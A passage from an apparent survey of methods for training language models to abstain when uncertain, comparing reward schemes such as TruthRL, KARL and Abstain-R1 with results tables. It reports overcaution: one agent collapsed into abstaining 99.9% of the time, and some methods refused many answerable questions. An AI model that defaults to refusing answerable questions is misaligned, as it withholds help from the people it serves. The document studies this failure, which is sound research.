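| Llama 3.1 8B, Divide-Then-Align | 49.0% | 54.4% | 59.6% | 48.1% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ERA | 53.7% | 68.0% | 75.9% | 50.6% | 60.4% |

The models improved in different ways. Under ERA, Qwen3 answered many more questions correctly but abstained on fewer of the unanswerable ones, and its abstention F1 hardly changed. Llama became much better at abstaining, with a smaller gain in answering. Removing the memory head sharply reduced abstention F1, so the second estimate seems useful regardless of what its score measures.

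To test models on unfamiliar questions, Shin and colleagues used GPT-4o to write questions about events listed on Wikipedia's pages for the years 2010 to 2025. Each question came with a pool of one passage that contained the answer, four that a language model wrote on the same topic without the answer, and five random ones. Divide-Then-Align abstained on most of the unanswerable questions but also refused many it should have answered. On Qwen3, ERA had roughly twice the answer F1 of Divide-Then-Align and still had a high abstention F1. Shin and colleagues report similar advantages with Llama 3.1 and ChatQA.

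This supports their view that Divide-Then-Align had partly memorised when to refuse. It is weaker evidence about unseen facts. Although the questions were new, many of the events happened years before these models' training ended, so the answers may have been in the training data.

### Rewarding abstention directly

Another approach lets the model write its own replies and scores them. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several replies to a question, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. The methods below mostly use group relative policy optimisation, which judges each reply against the others in its group. If reply $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

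$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

A reward for correctness alone discourages abstention. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both receive −1, training on a group of replies that contains only those two kinds favors neither. When the group also contains a correct answer, training makes both less likely. *BAPO* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained with this kind of reward to search for answers. Accuracy rose from 41.25% to 51.25%, while the share of "I don't know" replies fell from 18.75% to 3.65%.

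In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. With this reward, the model answered 56.6% of the test questions correctly and 19.4% wrongly, compared with 60.3% and 39.5% with the correctness reward. Correct answers fell by 3.7 percentage points, while errors fell by about half. The change is worthwhile if an error does more than about a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

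Changing the reward for abstention changes when answering pays. With 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and $r$ for an abstention, the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds $(1+r)/2$. Wei and colleagues tried three values:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
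| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of zero is best, but they judged the models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same scoring as the zero reward. If an error loses three times as many points as a correct answer gains, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 scores better. The right reward therefore depends on how harmful errors are in the intended use, as does the threshold for answering.

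Training can also fail to produce the behaviour that the reward favours. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and 0.05 for an abstention. Abstaining therefore has the higher expected reward only when the chance of a correct answer is below 5%, but the agent abstained 99.9% of the time and answered nothing correctly. Replying "not enough information" is easy to learn, whereas a correct answer requires several successful searches. An agent that had first learned to search from worked examples did not fall into near-constant abstention, even with an abstention reward of 0.2.

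Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, found the same problem in closed-book training with the three-way reward. Early on, many groups contain only errors and abstentions, and in these groups training favors abstaining. Once the model always abstains, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

Several teams avoid this by making the reward depend on what the model can do. Zhang, Fan and colleagues first measured the agent's success rate $p$ on each question, then set the basic reward for abstaining to

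$$1 - p^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is what they call the courage factor. At their preferred value of 0.2, abstaining earns 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. A further adjustment lowers the reward if the agent starts to abstain more than expected. Compared with no reward for abstaining, accuracy fell from 55.2% to 52.9%, and the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 66.2%.

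Gao and colleagues instead use the current group of replies to set the reward for abstaining. Abstaining earns −1, the same as an error, if any reply in the group is correct, and 1 if none is. An initial stage uses a correctness reward for part of the training data, so the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain. On Natural Questions without text, Llama 3.1 8B reached 42.7% correct and 16.7% wrong, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the ordinary three-way reward. The ordinary reward would still be better if the penalty for an error were above 1.5.

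This method counts a question as one the model can answer if at least one sampled answer is right, whereas Divide-Then-Align (Sun et al.) seems to require all ten to be right. Several guesses at a yes-or-no question will nearly always include a correct one, and the model then loses points for admitting that it doesn't know. The reward therefore encourages lucky guesses, which Divide-Then-Align penalizes.

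*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses different rewards for answerable and unanswerable questions. On an answerable question, a wrong answer gets 0 and "I don't know" gets −1. On an unanswerable one, "I don't know" gets 0.3, or 1 if the model also correctly explains the problem with the question. A model that has no idea of the answer should therefore guess unless it thinks the probability that the question is unanswerable is above 50% if it can explain the problem, or 77% if it can't. This scheme may suit a tutor helping with solvable exercises, but it is a poor incentive for a financial assistant.

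Training for abstention can make a model more cautious without making it better at recognising which questions it can answer. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro found that fine-tuned models abstained correctly more often on the Minecraft benchmark DECLINECRAFT but attempted fewer answerable questions. The 3-billion-parameter Abstain-R1 model abstained on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on the same share of unanswerable questions but attempted 78.7% of the answerable ones. Trust-Align models could abstain even more often, but only by attempting fewer answerable questions than any other model in the comparison.

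The benchmark's rule differs from the ones these models learned, because Trust-Align uses the context-only rule and Abstain-R1 was trained without documents. The comparison still suggests a useful control for any training method. A developer can prompt the original model to be more cautious until it abstains as often as the trained one, then check which model answers more questions correctly.
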